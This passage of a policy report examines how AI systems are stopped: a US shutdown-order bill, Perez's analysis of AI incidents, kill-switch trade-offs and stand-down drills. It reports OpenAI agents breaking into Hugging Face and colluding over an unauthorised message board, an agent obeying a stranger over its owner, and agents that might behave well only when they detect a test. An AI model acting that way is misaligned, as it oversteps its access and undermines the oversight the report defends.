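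The bill is narrower than they suggest in other respects. They say it addresses the problems behind the June order and the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But no one described an incident in June that the bill would cover. Researchers had persuaded a model to find software flaws, and no one reported that it had hidden anything or resisted a shutdown. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, and the bill excludes structured testing. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents reached another company's computers, but the draft doesn't settle that.

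The bill is stronger on verifying compliance. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its activity data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify this through an audit, an inspection or similar means. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

An audit of the model could miss work that continues outside it, such as a scheduled order or a tool that finishes its job after a cancellation.

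A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime. If the department doesn't reply within five days, the request fails automatically. The company can also appeal to a federal court within 60 days of the order.

### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The database contained 1,480 incidents when Perez took the data in May 2026. Perez used 80 to develop the method and left out another 187 because AI was incidental to the harm. In about 80% of the remaining 1,213, nobody stopped the system.

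| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private organisation | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

The figure depends on a strict definition of a stop, which excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study does not count this as a stop.

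Selective reporting also pushes the 80% figure up. Suppose agents go wrong 1,000 times in a year and people stop them in time in 900 cases. If journalists report 50 of the 100 failures but only five of the 900 successful stops, a database built from the news will contain 55 incidents and show a no-stop rate of 91%, when the true rate is 10%. Nobody knows how strong this effect is in the real database, so the 80% applies only to reported incidents and can't be used to estimate how often stop controls fail.

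Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents separately using fixed instructions. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two classifiers that both answer "nothing" most of the time will often agree by accident. Perez also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

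Kappa here was 0.46, which implies a chance agreement of about 63%. The models agreed in 60% of cases on whether a stop would have been possible, compared with about 41% by chance.

Perez set rules for resolving disagreements before applying them to the full set, and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm. Deciding the disputed cases the other way would have raised the no-stop rate to about 86%. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which both models had agreed, and five needed correcting.

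Perez's main argument is that the law is usually what is missing. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for it and 126 lacked the technology. However, deepfakes and similar content were counted as a legal gap under the instructions, even though, according to the same instructions, no technology could reliably screen such content beforehand. Treating that limit as the main obstacle would move many cases from the legal category to the technical one.

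The pattern reverses for autonomous systems. In cases where a stop was possible but absent, the gap was technical in 30 and legal in five. Only six of the 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots. The study therefore provides useful evidence about AI in general, but little about teams of software agents.

### Perez's proposals and the objections

Perez would require companies to stay able to stop an agentic system at every point where someone can halt it. Perez discusses controls such as revoking an agent's identity, removing its access to tools and disabling the hardware it runs on. These controls have to be beyond the agent's reach, since no instruction or training reliably makes a model stop. Public authorities would get an emergency power over infrastructure such as cloud services. Supervising authorities and independent evaluators would get an enforceable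 right to the evidence they need to decide whether to stop a system.

A second set of duties, for when a stop fails, includes having backup channels for sending the stop order, measures to contain and repair harm, and ways to continue essential work without AI.

A serious objection is that adding ways to stop a system also adds ways to stop it wrongly. In the study, one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had copied its owner's display name. Attackers can also target safety equipment. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely.

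To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each of three organisations could stop a whole system by itself. Each has a 10% chance of failing to act when a stop is needed and a 2% yearly chance of ordering a wrongful stop, and their errors are independent.

| Who can stop the system | A needed stop fails | At least one wrongful stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | 10% | 2% |
| Any of the three | 0.1% | 5.9% |
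| Two of the three together | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring two organisations to agree reduces both risks compared with relying on one, but it takes longer, so it could be useless against agents that spend money every few seconds. The last column assumes that two wrongful orders in the same year are enough to stop the system, so it slightly overstates the risk of a wrongful stop. The independence of the three organisations is also doubtful, since they might all act on the same mistaken report.

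TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises another objection, that government shutdowns could interrupt businesses that depend on a model. In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models, but a company that had built its whole workflow around Fable 5 would have lost more. Keeping a backup system or trained staff ready also costs money, even if nobody ever orders a stop. The US bill accounts for some of this by directing the department to consider the burden on small businesses and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

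A power to stop models can also become an informal power to approve them. One person told Axios that the June order had created "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would avoid upsetting the White House. Clear conditions for stopping a model and a quick way to appeal would reduce this danger. Perez argues that lawmakers should weigh the risks of both stopping too much and stopping too little.

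### Stand-down drills

Legal authority to stop an AI system is of little use if the system doesn't stop when ordered to. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations hold a stand-down drill before giving agents access to their systems. They would order the agents to stop, then check that the agents had lost access and had stopped acting. Military buyers could also use such a drill to test the deactivation that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons.

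The agents have to work as a team during the drill, because testing them separately can miss what they do together. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately but communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined in.

A shutdown drill should check separately that the agents have stopped and that they have lost access. If the purchasing agents stop when told, they may still have permission to make payments, so the manager has to try their credentials herself. If she withdraws the permissions first, the agents can't buy anything even if they are still trying to, so she also has to check what is running. The drill should use test accounts in place of real suppliers and take place while the agents are busy, because otherwise a lack of orders might only mean that they had nothing to buy.

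The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a similar test with stricter measurements. The withdrawal of authority should reach every delegated process and queued job, and records outside the AI's control should confirm it. Organisations should measure how long this takes, including occasional dangerous delays that a good average could obscure. They should also reassess the system whenever they change the model, its tools, its permissions or the way it delegates work.

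Passing the drill would show that this version of the system stopped within the measured time under those conditions. Evidence that the agents lost access carries over to real use better than evidence that they obeyed, because revoking a credential doesn't depend on how the agents behave. Agents might obey an order in a drill because they recognise the test, and a short drill could miss work scheduled for later.

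One successful drill is weak evidence about rare failures. If a stop fails 5% of the time, there is still a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 drills in a row will succeed. An organisation would need 59 consecutive successes to have 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 5%, assuming the drills were independent and resembled real use. Running so many drills is realistic only if software can run most of them automatically.

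People also need practice stopping systems. In February 2026 an escalator near Boston trapped a man, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button. He later died. The transit authority then reminded passengers about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone pressed one within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the reminders worked, but a drill that includes the staff would at least show whether they know where the control is and who may use it.

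### Changing a limit or a goal by law

The dispute over Fable 5 ended with a tighter limit on the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier to screen requests, and reports that in more than 99% of cases it blocks the technique Amazon found. Blocked requests go to an older model. The classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often. Because it took time to build, officials who wanted only this change would still have had to choose between stopping the model temporarily and leaving the bypass open.

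Under the US bill, the department writing the rules must consider requiring companies to be able to take such intermediate measures: slowing a model down, restricting one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. These changes affect the model for its users, and they may not match what a principal wants from a particular team. If the government halved the model's speed, the purchasing agents might spend $30 a second instead of $60, but they would still buy furniture for an office that the manager no longer wanted.

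Article 14(4)(e) also mentions intervening in a system's operation as an alternative to interrupting it. Intervening could include setting a new risk limit, but the provision doesn't define the term or specify how to show that the system has adopted the change. Eurasia Review is more specific about risk, proposing to reduce an AI system's permissions when it can no longer establish that an important input is reliable, and to renew them only on current evidence.

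None of these measures specifies a test for whether agents have adopted a new goal, even though that is harder to verify than whether they have stopped. If the company in the hiring example changed the job from sales to customer support, an inspector would have to read the agents' decisions to see whether they still favoured applicants with sales experience.
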